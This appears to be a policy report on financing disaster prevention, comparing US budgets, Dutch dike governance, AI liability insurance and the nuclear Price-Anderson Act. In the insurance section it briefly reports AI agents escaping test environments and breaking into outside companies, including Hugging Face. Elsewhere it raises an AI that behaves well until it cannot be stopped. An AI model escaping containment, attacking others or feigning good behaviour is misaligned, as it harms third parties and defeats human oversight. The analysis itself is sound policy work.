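| Gilens and colleagues | Imaginary governors, and referendums | Would voters reward prevention if they knew about it and had little else to weigh? | Yes, more than relief |

The survey's imaginary governor has no party, scandals or record on other issues, and every respondent learns what he spent. In a real election, most voters never hear about spending on a levee. Gilens and colleagues accept this and blame thin news coverage, along with officials who wrongly think that voters care mainly about relief. They may be right, but a politician deciding what to fund this year still faces the electorate that Healy and Malhotra observed. Nicholas Short was more hopeful in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their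 Political Party* (2026), saying a backlash was unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, had support from both parties, and came with a clear explanation.

### American budgets since Covid-19

In September 2021, while Covid-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House published a plan to prepare for the next pandemic. It would have spent $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, tests and treatments, among other things. That was about 1.4 per cent of the federal government's roughly $4.6 trillion in Covid relief.

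The administration asked for a first instalment of $15 billion in a large spending bill, which died in the Senate. In 2022 it asked for more than $80 billion over five years, and Congress did not provide that either. A law passed that December created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but not the large fund the plan depended on. In 2023 the administration put $5 billion into new vaccines and treatments, mostly by moving leftover Covid money. More than a million Americans had died of Covid by then, but the victims of the next pandemic were still unknown, and the benefits of preparing for it would have reached them under some later president.

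Grants for floods and storms did better for a while. A 2018 law let the president set aside money for prevention, equal to 6 per cent of what the government spent on major disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this money to start Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a programme that helped states and towns pay for projects such as flood walls and stronger power lines. Tying prevention to relief was clever because voters rewarded politicians for relief spending, and that spending also increased the prevention fund.

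In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending the programme, which it called wasteful and political, and cancelled applications going back to 2020. Twenty states sued. In August a federal judge stopped the agency from spending about $4 billion of the programme's money on anything else, and in December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful. For much of 2025 the White House also stopped approving the separate prevention grants that had normally followed a major disaster. In March 2026 Georgia Tech described responsibility for preventing disasters as moving back to the states.

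Towns that had planned a flood wall lost at least a year, whatever the courts decided. Because the law earmarked the money, the states had grounds to sue, which supporters of the pandemic plan never had. But the earmark did not ensure that funding continued under an administration that disliked the programme.

### How the Dutch pay for dikes

About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and more than half could flood from the sea or rivers. Local water boards, of which there are now 21, have maintained the dikes since the thirteenth century. Residents elect most of the members every four years, and each board levies its own taxes, which together raise about €4 billion a year for dikes, drainage and sewage treatment. Candidates have few other subjects to campaign on, so a member who neglects the dikes can't make up for it with a popular policy on schools.

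The boards alone were not enough. There were more than 2,500 around 1950, many of them small and poor, and government engineers had been warning since before the war that some dikes were too low. On the night of 31 January 1953 a storm broke through the dikes in the south-west and killed 1,836 people. Within three weeks the government appointed a Delta Committee, whose plan became law in 1958. The state closed off or protected most of the sea inlets in the south-west and finished the last big barrier, near Rotterdam, in 1997.

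The committee also had to decide how high a dike should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as an economic problem, in which a dike should be raised until the next raise would cost more than the damage it prevents. Suppose a flood would do €50 billion of damage, and each raise costs €100 million and makes a flood ten times less likely.

| Raise | Yearly chance of a flood, before and after | Damage avoided a year | Value of that for ever, at 3 per cent interest | Worth €100 million? |
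|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | €45 million | €1.5 billion | Yes |
| Second | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | €4.5 million | €150 million | Yes |
| Third | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | €450,000 | €15 million | No |

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning led to strict standards. The committee's standard for the most populous part of the coast was to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years. After Katrina, the United States rebuilt the defences of New Orleans to withstand a storm expected once in 100 years.

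The Dutch renewed the system in a calmer period. In 2007 the government appointed a second Delta Committee to look at rising seas, and it reported in 2008. Katrina had alarmed Dutch engineers, and high rivers had forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes in 1995, but there had been no new flood on the scale of 1953. A law in force since 2012 set up three things that now work together:

- The Delta Programme is a national plan for flood safety and fresh water, which the government sends to parliament each September with the budget.
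- The Delta Commissioner, an official outside party politics, draws up the programme and reports on progress. The first, Wim Kuijken, served from 2010 to the end of 2018, through three general elections.
- The Delta Fund is a separate part of the national budget with amounts planned more than a decade ahead.

New legal standards followed in 2017. They limit the yearly chance of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 for anyone living behind a dike, and are stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great damage. The dikes must meet them by 2050. When a board strengthens a major dike, it pays 10 per cent of the cost, all the boards together pay 40 per cent, and the state pays half. Each board therefore has some reason to keep costs down, and poor districts can still afford strong dikes.

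The second Delta Committee put the cost at €1.2 to €1.6 billion a year until 2050, or about €70 to €100 for each resident at the time. Spending from the fund has generally been near that range. The sum is too small and too regular to be much of an election issue, and the system keeps going because it doesn't need voters to think about floods at each election. Dutch voters do not seem unusually far-sighted. A 2014 review of Dutch water policy by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, found that citizens knew little about their flood risk and took their safety for granted.

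The Dutch system has weaknesses. Parliament votes on the flood defence fund every year and could cut it. Local opposition can also delay the work. Residents who wanted to save old houses and landscapes held up river dike improvements for years, until the high water of 1995 ended the dispute. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for disasters when ruling elites are motivated and the state is capable. The Netherlands had both, so its institutions don't fully explain its success. Copying them might achieve little in a country with neither.

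### Which parts would work for AI

The water boards are the hardest part to copy. If 200,000 people live behind the dike in the example, the first increase in its height is worth €225 a year to each of them, compared with the $3 that a citizen would gain from the hypothetical AI rule. They all live in one district, where the board can tax them, and hardly anyone outside it benefits from the dike without paying. The people an AI safeguard protects are spread over the whole world, so no board could tax them and no candidate could run for office as their local representative. Los Angeles voters paid for other people's levees in 2006, so a national vote for AI safeguards is not hopeless, but it would probably have to come at a moment of alarm.

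Dutch legal standards would also be hard to apply to AI. The 1 in 100,000 rule works because engineers can estimate how often the sea reaches a given height and how likely a dike is to fail. No such estimates exist for AI, so a law would have to use a testing target instead, like the one modelled on the asteroid search. That target would measure how much testing was done more than how safe the systems were.

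The role of commissioner would transfer to AI more easily, since the job does not depend on where the protected people live. An AI safety commissioner could publish a plan each year alongside the budget, with its cost and a list of what the government had failed to fund. These reports would give the press and the opposition specific points to raise between disasters. The commissioner would need a term longer than one government's and a legal right to publish without permission. Reviews would also need to be more frequent than in the Netherlands. The Dutch review their main decisions every six years, and on that schedule a plan written shortly before ChatGPT's release in 2022 would not yet have been reviewed.

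A multi-year fund could work as well, if it paid for things governments buy, such as testing laboratories, protection against engineered viruses and research on controlling AI. Fixing the uses in advance would reduce some of the suspicion described in Gailmard and Patty's model. The American experience suggests that the law should require the government to spend the money, since the 2018 act only let the president set it aside. The Dutch state pays its share from general taxes, which give no particular group a reason to oppose the fund. Jones's proposed tax on AI chips would raise money from the industry that creates the risk, but it would also give a few rich companies a reason to fight the fund every year.

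No fund or commissioner could order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Dike-building is mostly public work, and the Dutch state can compel a landowner to sell land needed for a dike. With AI, private companies would have to do much of the prevention, and public money would not stop them from resisting a rule that delayed a release.

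## Insurers and AI losses

American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still base many of their fire laws on its model codes. The insurers cared about wiring and sprinklers because they paid when buildings burned. An insurer that had to pay for AI disasters would likewise want developers to be careful, and unlike a Dutch-style commissioner, it could refuse to insure a careless one. Insurers have mostly avoided covering such losses. In 2025 and 2026, dozens of them asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and the largest coverage reported for a frontier developer is a few hundred million dollars.

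### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer collects small premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. To set the premium, it needs to know roughly how often losses happen and how much they cost. Losses should strike different customers in different years, so that total claims stay fairly steady from year to year, and the insurer must be able to afford the worst year. It also needs to see how its customers behave. Otherwise it faces moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay, and adverse selection, where the people most eager to buy insurance are those who know they are a bad risk.

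In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, turned conditions like these into nine tests that the industry still uses. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. AI failed three, struggled with five and passed one, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI failed on the size of the largest possible loss and on insurers' ability to see what customers do with it. CSIS gives the third failure as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another, and AI does badly on both.

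Those verdicts concern everyday AI, and a catastrophe would be even harder to insure. Known AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These losses don't help actuaries estimate how likely AI is to kill a million people. Insurers also know little about the most dangerous models, because developers restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

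### How shared losses raise the price

Even an insurer that knew the odds exactly would struggle if all the losses came at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each buy $10 million of cover, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of losing the full amount. The expected claim is $10,000 a year per policy.

If the companies' losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. The chance of more than 21 claims is below 1 in 1,000, so an insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in a thousand must be able to pay $210 million. It has $100 million from premiums and needs another $110 million from investors. If they want 10 per cent a year for risking it, that adds $1,100 to the price of each policy.

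Now suppose all 10,000 companies run the same AI model, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of failing everywhere at once. Each company's risk is the same as before, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in a year when the model fails.

| | Separate losses | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claim per policy | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total the insurer must be able to pay | $210 million | $100 billion |
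| Money needed from investors | $110 million | $99.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money, per policy | $1,100 | $999,000 |
| Premium, before expenses | $11,100 | $1,009,000 |

The premium is now about 100 times the expected claim, or a tenth of the sum insured every year. No sensible company would pay that to cover a loss expected once in a thousand years. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, lower such prices by using the same money to back unrelated risks, such as Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes. If the $99.9 billion backed ten unrelated risks of this size, the premium would fall to about $110,000, still 11 times the expected claim. Spreading money across risks stops working when one loss approaches the industry's total capital.

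The policy could be cheap if the insurer did not hold enough money to pay the claims. European rules require insurers to be able to survive a 1-in-200 year, but not a 1-in-1,000 event. An insurer could sell the shared-model policies for $10,000 each, look very profitable for a long time, and then pay almost none of the claims when the model failed. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford one provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

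### Developers who cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Each firm covered by the invented rule had a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. Suppose one of them has $50 billion that a court could seize. It causes an expected $2 billion of harm a year, but its expected legal bill is only $10 million a year, because it cannot lose more than the $50 billion.

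The rule's safeguards, which remove a tenth of the danger, would save this firm $1 million a year in expected damages and cost it $20 million. The firm would need to have $1 trillion to lose before the threat of lawsuits made the safeguards worth buying. Some AI developers are worth more than that on the stock market, but much of that value is expected future profit, which might disappear before a court could award it to victims.

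A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance, since most of the premium would cover damages it would never pay. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. The firm then pays a yearly premium for the risk of a remote disaster, and the premium can fall when the firm takes more care. Some evidence suggests that this works. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that small oil and gas drillers' environmental record improved after Texas tightened its insurance requirements. But a leaking well is a much smaller and more familiar risk than an AI catastrophe.

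### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wordings that underpin roughly 82 per cent of American property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Its optional exclusions for generative AI came into use in January 2026. Jergler (2026) describes three in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury, and another removes bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work. A catastrophe would consist of bodily injury and property damage, which were among the few AI losses that the Geneva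 Association had found ordinary policies still covered.

Some insurers wrote their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the complaint mentioned AI. AIG and Great American also asked to exclude AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cited the Financial Times. AIG told Illinois regulators that AI claims would probably increase, but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made similar requests. State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to PYMNTS, which cited The Information. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that had filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

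These filings are poor evidence that insurers fear a catastrophe. American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, and the insurers cited suits over matters such as false statements by chatbots. An exclusion written for those cases also removes cover for a disaster, even if nobody at the insurer was thinking about one.

Frontier developers could buy only limited cover. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. A person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower, and everyone agreed that it fell far short of the copyright claims the company might face. Even $300 million is 0.003 per cent of the $10 trillion disaster. EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and that Anthropic was reportedly paying part of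 its settlement from its own funds. OpenAI's standard contract also limits what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, which leaves much of the risk with the customer.

Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its October 2026 filing to go public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also said losses might be beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

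Specialist insurers now cover some losses that other insurers exclude. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 that pays out when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. AIUC insures only customers that meet its own safety standard for AI agents, which outside evaluators check every quarter. This resembles what the fire insurers did, but the AI policies mostly address the harms of a business whose chatbot or agent goes wrong.

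In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story based on interviews with executives and analysts, found that most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applied rather than dropping the risk. QBE said its cyber policies would still pay if AI led to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley confirmed in September that its cyber policies covered AI-related losses, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026).

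Other insurers were discussing exclusions for events in which one model harms many organisations at once. On 10 July, 11 days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In November the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her company sells evidence that would help insurers price AI, so she has a commercial interest. But the reports are consistent with insurers continuing to cover ordinary hacks while excluding losses that hit many customers at once, as the premiums in the example would lead them to do.

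### The lobby that insurers could have been

Olson expected small groups with large stakes to organise, and insurers are such a group. American car insurers have funded an institute since 1959, and its crash tests have pushed manufacturers towards safer designs. Insurers sometimes lobby for stricter laws too. If they carried the risk of an AI catastrophe, they would have a financial reason to support rules to prevent one.

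Insurers would lobby harder for the rule if they had more at stake. An insurer with $300 million at stake would save $30,000 a year in expected claims under the rule, which would not pay for one lobbyist. With $50 billion at stake, it would save $5 million a year, as much as the invented firm's whole campaign against the rule would cost, but nobody sells anything close to that much cover. Insurers would probably value the rule above the expected saving, because they fear ruin.

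Insurers might also be less useful allies than the example of fire codes suggests. CSIS describes a 2025 study by law professor Daniel Schwarcz and policy scholar Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers competed on price, checked customers' security superficially, and paid ransoms that may have encouraged more attacks. An insurer can also cut its costs by helping a customer escape liability, without improving safety.

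The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that the worry about AI cover is overblown, because existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a specialised market would grow as it did for cyber risks. That may well be right for chatbots and data leaks. But the cyber market took about 20 years and several large breaches to mature, and this would be a bad way to learn to price AI catastrophes because some would have to happen first.

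### Making developers carry the risk

Nobody could collect damages after the worst AI disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, therefore proposed that courts award punitive damages earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind that could have been catastrophic. The developer would pay these in addition to compensating the victims, and the amount would reflect the uninsurable risk it took.

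Suppose releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $100 million. It also carries a 1-in-50 chance of a lesser accident of the same kind, which would do $50 million of damage. If a court adds $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the lesser accident happens, the developer will pay an average of $100 million in punitive damages per release, equal to the expected uninsurable harm. It then has a reason to spend up to that sum on removing the danger.

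The proposal works less well when the danger is large. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the punitive award would have to be $500 billion, and most developers would again be unable to pay. Weil would therefore combine the proposal with compulsory insurance, but some states, including California, do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. American courts usually reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. The award in the example would be a hundred times that compensation, so the proposal would probably need new legislation and might face a constitutional challenge. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Some disasters might also come without warning, for instance if an AI system behaved well until it could no longer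 be stopped.

Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, as the United States does for nuclear plants, where pooled industry money and federal law back private insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case for compulsory insurance and analyzes when insurance reduces harm despite the moral hazard it creates. Cristian Trout works for AIUC and so has an interest in the paper's conclusions, although AIUC did not fund it.

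Trout argues that insurance can help only where something already makes firms careless, and he finds several such causes among frontier AI developers. These firms may be unable to pay the damages they would owe after an accident. They are racing for market share, and a firm that funds expensive safety research shares the benefit with its rivals. Many are also run by optimistic founders who have never experienced a disaster. These causes matter most for large accidents that hurt bystanders rather than customers.

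Whether insurers make firms safer depends on how they handle moral hazard. They can leave the firm to bear part of each loss, vary the premium with its conduct, inspect it, or refuse to cover it. Trout expects their success to depend on the kind of firm, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. For example, insurers competing for customers may underprice the risk, and an insurer's competitors may profit from safety research it paid for.

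Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate, covering only a few large developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He says it should encourage these developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together. It should also bar "pure captives", insurers that a developer sets up to cover only itself, because they rely on the developer's own money and judgment. Trout thinks insurers do better when a developer is liable without proof of fault, because there is less to gain from legal manoeuvring. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the law requires it.

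If the mutual had $20 billion at stake, near the low end of the industry pool that AIUC and others proposed in July 2026, it could expect to lose $20 million a year. The invented rule would save it $2 million a year, far less than the rule's annual cost of $100 million, so lower premiums alone would not persuade developers to adopt the safeguards. The mutual would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because if the law required insurance, a developer without it would have to stop operating. In effect, the mutual would license frontier models, which is more than SB 1047 asked of any public agency. Developers would presumably fight such a law as hard as they fought SB 1047, and a mutual they owned might be slow to refuse cover to one of them.

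Trout also accepts that insurance works on accidents and can do little about deliberate attacks and misuse, which would include a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help. CSIS would start with an easier step, a national database of AI incidents that would give insurers a record of losses. It also wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS project.

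### Safety that customers pay for

Companies do a good deal of safety work without insurers or laws, because unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much they would do. In this setup, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The supplier first decides how much to spend on making the language model safer. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using it, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell.

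More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, an agency that gets no help from the supplier buys data in proportion to the square root of what each accident costs it, so an agency whose accidents become four times as expensive buys twice as much data. Competition strengthens the motive, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes customers from the others. The agencies then spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. But fiercer competition can shrink their profits enough to reduce total spending on safety.

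The supplier may spend too little on safety, even though its work makes every agency safer. Suppose an improvement costs $700,000 and is worth $100,000 to each of ten agencies, or $1 million in total. If the supplier can collect only half of that in fees, it gets $500,000 and doesn't make the improvement. Together, the agencies would pay more, but each negotiates alone. This is Olson's free-riding problem in a small group. Tsoy finds that audits, minimum standards or subsidies could raise safety spending. But standards that are too strict could drive the supplier out of the market.

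The model is good evidence that some safety is profitable, so the law need not supply all of it. It is of little use for understanding catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes, because it covers frequent, modest errors that more training data can reduce. It also assumes that the businesses are alike, that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and that AI does not let one business drive the others out. In the main version, the supplier is not liable and its reputation does not suffer, though Tsoy reports similar results when it is liable.

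In the model, a company tries to prevent accidents because of what they would cost the business. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, making it a thousand times worse adds nothing to the company's loss, so the motive to prevent it stops growing with the harm. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't insult them or invent a refund policy. Some of the same training also teaches the chatbot to refuse to help with crimes, so people who aren't customers get part of the benefit for free. But a travel agency has no use for a test of whether the chatbot could help somebody build a biological weapon, and it won't pay its supplier to run one.

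## Nuclear power's accident liability law

When companies wanted to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s, American insurers faced a problem much like the one AI now presents. Nobody could calculate the odds of a disaster, and a single disaster could ruin any insurer. The insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of liability cover per plant, which the companies thought far too little. Congress responded in September 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act limits what the nuclear industry can owe after an accident, and since 1975 it has also made the owners of large reactors help pay for accidents at each other's plants. A 2025 proposal would make frontier AI developers share accident costs in a similar way.

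### Why the industry wanted the law

The nuclear industry asked for Price-Anderson, whereas SB 1047 faced opposition from companies it would have regulated. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) drafted the Price-Anderson bill on the assumption that companies would not build reactors without more protection than private insurers sold. Suppliers had as much to fear as power companies, because a manufacturer such as General Electric might make a modest profit on a reactor but lose its whole business in lawsuits if the reactor failed.

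*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that power companies and suppliers told Congress in 1957, and again at later renewals of the Act, that they would probably stay out of the industry without some limit on liability. The companies stood to benefit from a limit, so they had a reason to say this whether or not it was true. Nobody can test the claim, because no large American power reactor has ever run without the Act.

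The fear does look real, though. In 2026 a $40 billion plan for Japan to help fund small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama ran into trouble because Japanese lenders worried that they might have to pay for a meltdown, according to *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news. American officials had given them only verbal assurances that they would not.

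In Wilson's table the 1957 law was client politics, because a few companies gained a great deal while the taxpayers who took on the risk each had little at stake. But the industry needed the law renewed every decade or two to cover new reactors, and Congress used the renewals of 1975, 1988 and 2005 to make owners responsible for more of the cost of an accident. In 2024 Congress extended the law to the end of 2065. It can still amend the law at any time, but the industry won't need another renewal for about 40 years.

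### The layers of cover

Compensation now comes in two layers, and the total is capped. The owners of each plant must first buy as much liability insurance as the private market will sell, currently $500 million per site, from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The NRC calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. If the money still falls short, a 5 per cent surcharge raises the limit to about $166 million per reactor.

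The scheme includes 95 reactors, so the total comes to $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, and the president would have to send it a plan for paying victims in full. But the Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The federal government's part has shrunk to nothing for large reactors:

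| | 1957 | 1982 | 1988 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Most that owners owe per reactor | nothing | $5 million | $63 million | $158 million, or $166 million with the surcharge |
| Federal money | $500 million | none | none | none |
| Cap on total liability | $560 million | $560 million | $7.3 billion | $16.3 billion |

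The 1957 cap of $560 million would be worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, so the limit has roughly tripled after inflation. Federal backing for large reactors ended in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th one. By then, $5 million for each reactor plus $160 million of insurance added up to $560 million. The government still backs reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts, and the $560 million limit still applies to them.

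The Act also makes it easier for victims to win compensation. After a severe release of radiation, they must prove that the radiation injured them and what the injury cost, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim from the reactor's operator without working out which supplier was at fault, because the same cover protects the suppliers.

### Who would pay for a $10 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a plant does $10 billion of damage to the public. The insurers pay the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, is $100 million each, which is below the limit.

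| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| The owner of the reactor that failed | $100 million |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $9.4 billion |
| Taxpayers | nothing |

Victims would wait for some of this money, because owners cannot be made to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. The industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and finish in the fifth year. Arceneaux and colleagues calculated that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million per reactor a year. Testimony to the United States Senate in 2002 expressed less confidence, because power companies had by then sold many plants to newly restructured owners whose finances were harder to judge. If some owners defaulted, the insurers' pool would advance only $30 million, less than a third of one reactor's share in this example.

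The owner whose reactor failed would pay 1 per cent of the public's losses. It would also lose the reactor and have to clean up the site. The NRC requires owners to carry a separate insurance policy of at least $1.06 billion for the clean-up. That requirement dates from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, where the clean-up took about 12 years and cost $973 million.

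A $30 billion accident would exhaust the scheme's funds and leave Congress to deal with the remaining $13.7 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of the damage their worst accidents would do, and these ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service. Because the disaster involved three reactors, the American liability limit for a similar accident would be about $48 billion.

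### What the scheme has paid, and whether the cap is a subsidy

Claims from American accidents have never come close to reaching the second layer. Three Mile Island produced the largest claims. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Claims came to $42 million and legal and other expenses to $29 million, together about half of the $140 million of insurance available at the time.

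Critics say that the cap subsidises nuclear power, because owners do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed source of money and that taxpayers have paid next to nothing. Economists' estimates of the subsidy differ widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year for each reactor under the 1988 rules. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million.

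A rough calculation favours the lower figure. Arceneaux and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance of a core-damage accident over ten years. If that covers all American reactors together, the chance for each is about 1 in 19,000 a year. If one in ten of those accidents did $57 billion of damage, the cap would spare the industry about $41 billion in each of those cases, an average subsidy of roughly $200,000 per reactor per year. If all of them did that much damage, the subsidy would be about $2 million. A subsidy of $22 million would require a $57 billion accident somewhere in the country about every 20 years.

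But that is the average loss, and an insurer would charge far more to cover a rare, enormous loss, as in the previous section's shared-model example. The subsidy could be many times larger if measured by the price of full cover, but nobody can observe that price because nobody sells full cover.

Even without the cap, owners would not necessarily pay for all the damage. A company that owned one plant would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $10 billion accident, and without the second layer its victims would get only the insurance money and the proceeds from selling what was left of the plant. The critics' case is strongest for accidents that do more than $16.3 billion of damage, and against owners who could have paid more than their share.

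### How reactor owners came to police each other

Under the Act, reactor owners have a direct financial interest in how well other companies run their reactors. An accident anywhere in the country could cost an owner up to $166 million for each reactor it owns. Owners also benefit when claims are low, because insurers set aside about three quarters of each premium and ten years later refund part of it based on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 insurers returned $53 million, or 92 per cent of what they had set aside in 2008.

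In 1979, after Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Teams visit a plant and report on its strengths and weaknesses, and its managers must answer in writing. The reports are private. But at a closed meeting each year, INPO shows the companies' chief executives a ranking of the industry's plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

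Shared liability explains only a small part of this. When the companies founded INPO, an accident elsewhere could have cost them at most $5 million per reactor, and they had operated under that rule for more than three years without setting up inspections. The expected cost is modest even at today's limit. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident over ten years, and every such accident used up the whole pool, each reactor would owe about $830,000 a year on average, less than its owner pays for ordinary liability insurance.

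The owners had much more to lose from a public reaction that closed their plants than from retrospective premiums. After Fukushima, Japan shut all 54 of its reactors within about a year, and Germany phased out all 17 of its own by 2023. A large reactor that sells 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 5 cents each earns $400 million, so one year's closure would cost its owner more than twice the largest retrospective premium. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says more broadly that companies supported INPO because they recognised that any one company's actions affected all of them.

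Insurance premiums probably affect nuclear safety less than people say. Northwood University's *Free Markets Promoting Nuclear Safety*, an opinion piece by a student, reports that premiums rise and fall with a plant's INPO rating. But according to Arceneaux and colleagues, the liability insurers' list of rating factors has the reactor's size and location at the top. It also includes the plant's operating record and its performance with regulators, but not its INPO rating. That rating is more likely to affect premiums for the separate insurance against damage to the plant itself, which comes from a mutual company that the industry owns. The liability premium for a site with one reactor averages about $1.1 million a year, roughly what the reactor earns in a day, so a discount would not persuade an owner to rebuild a safety system.

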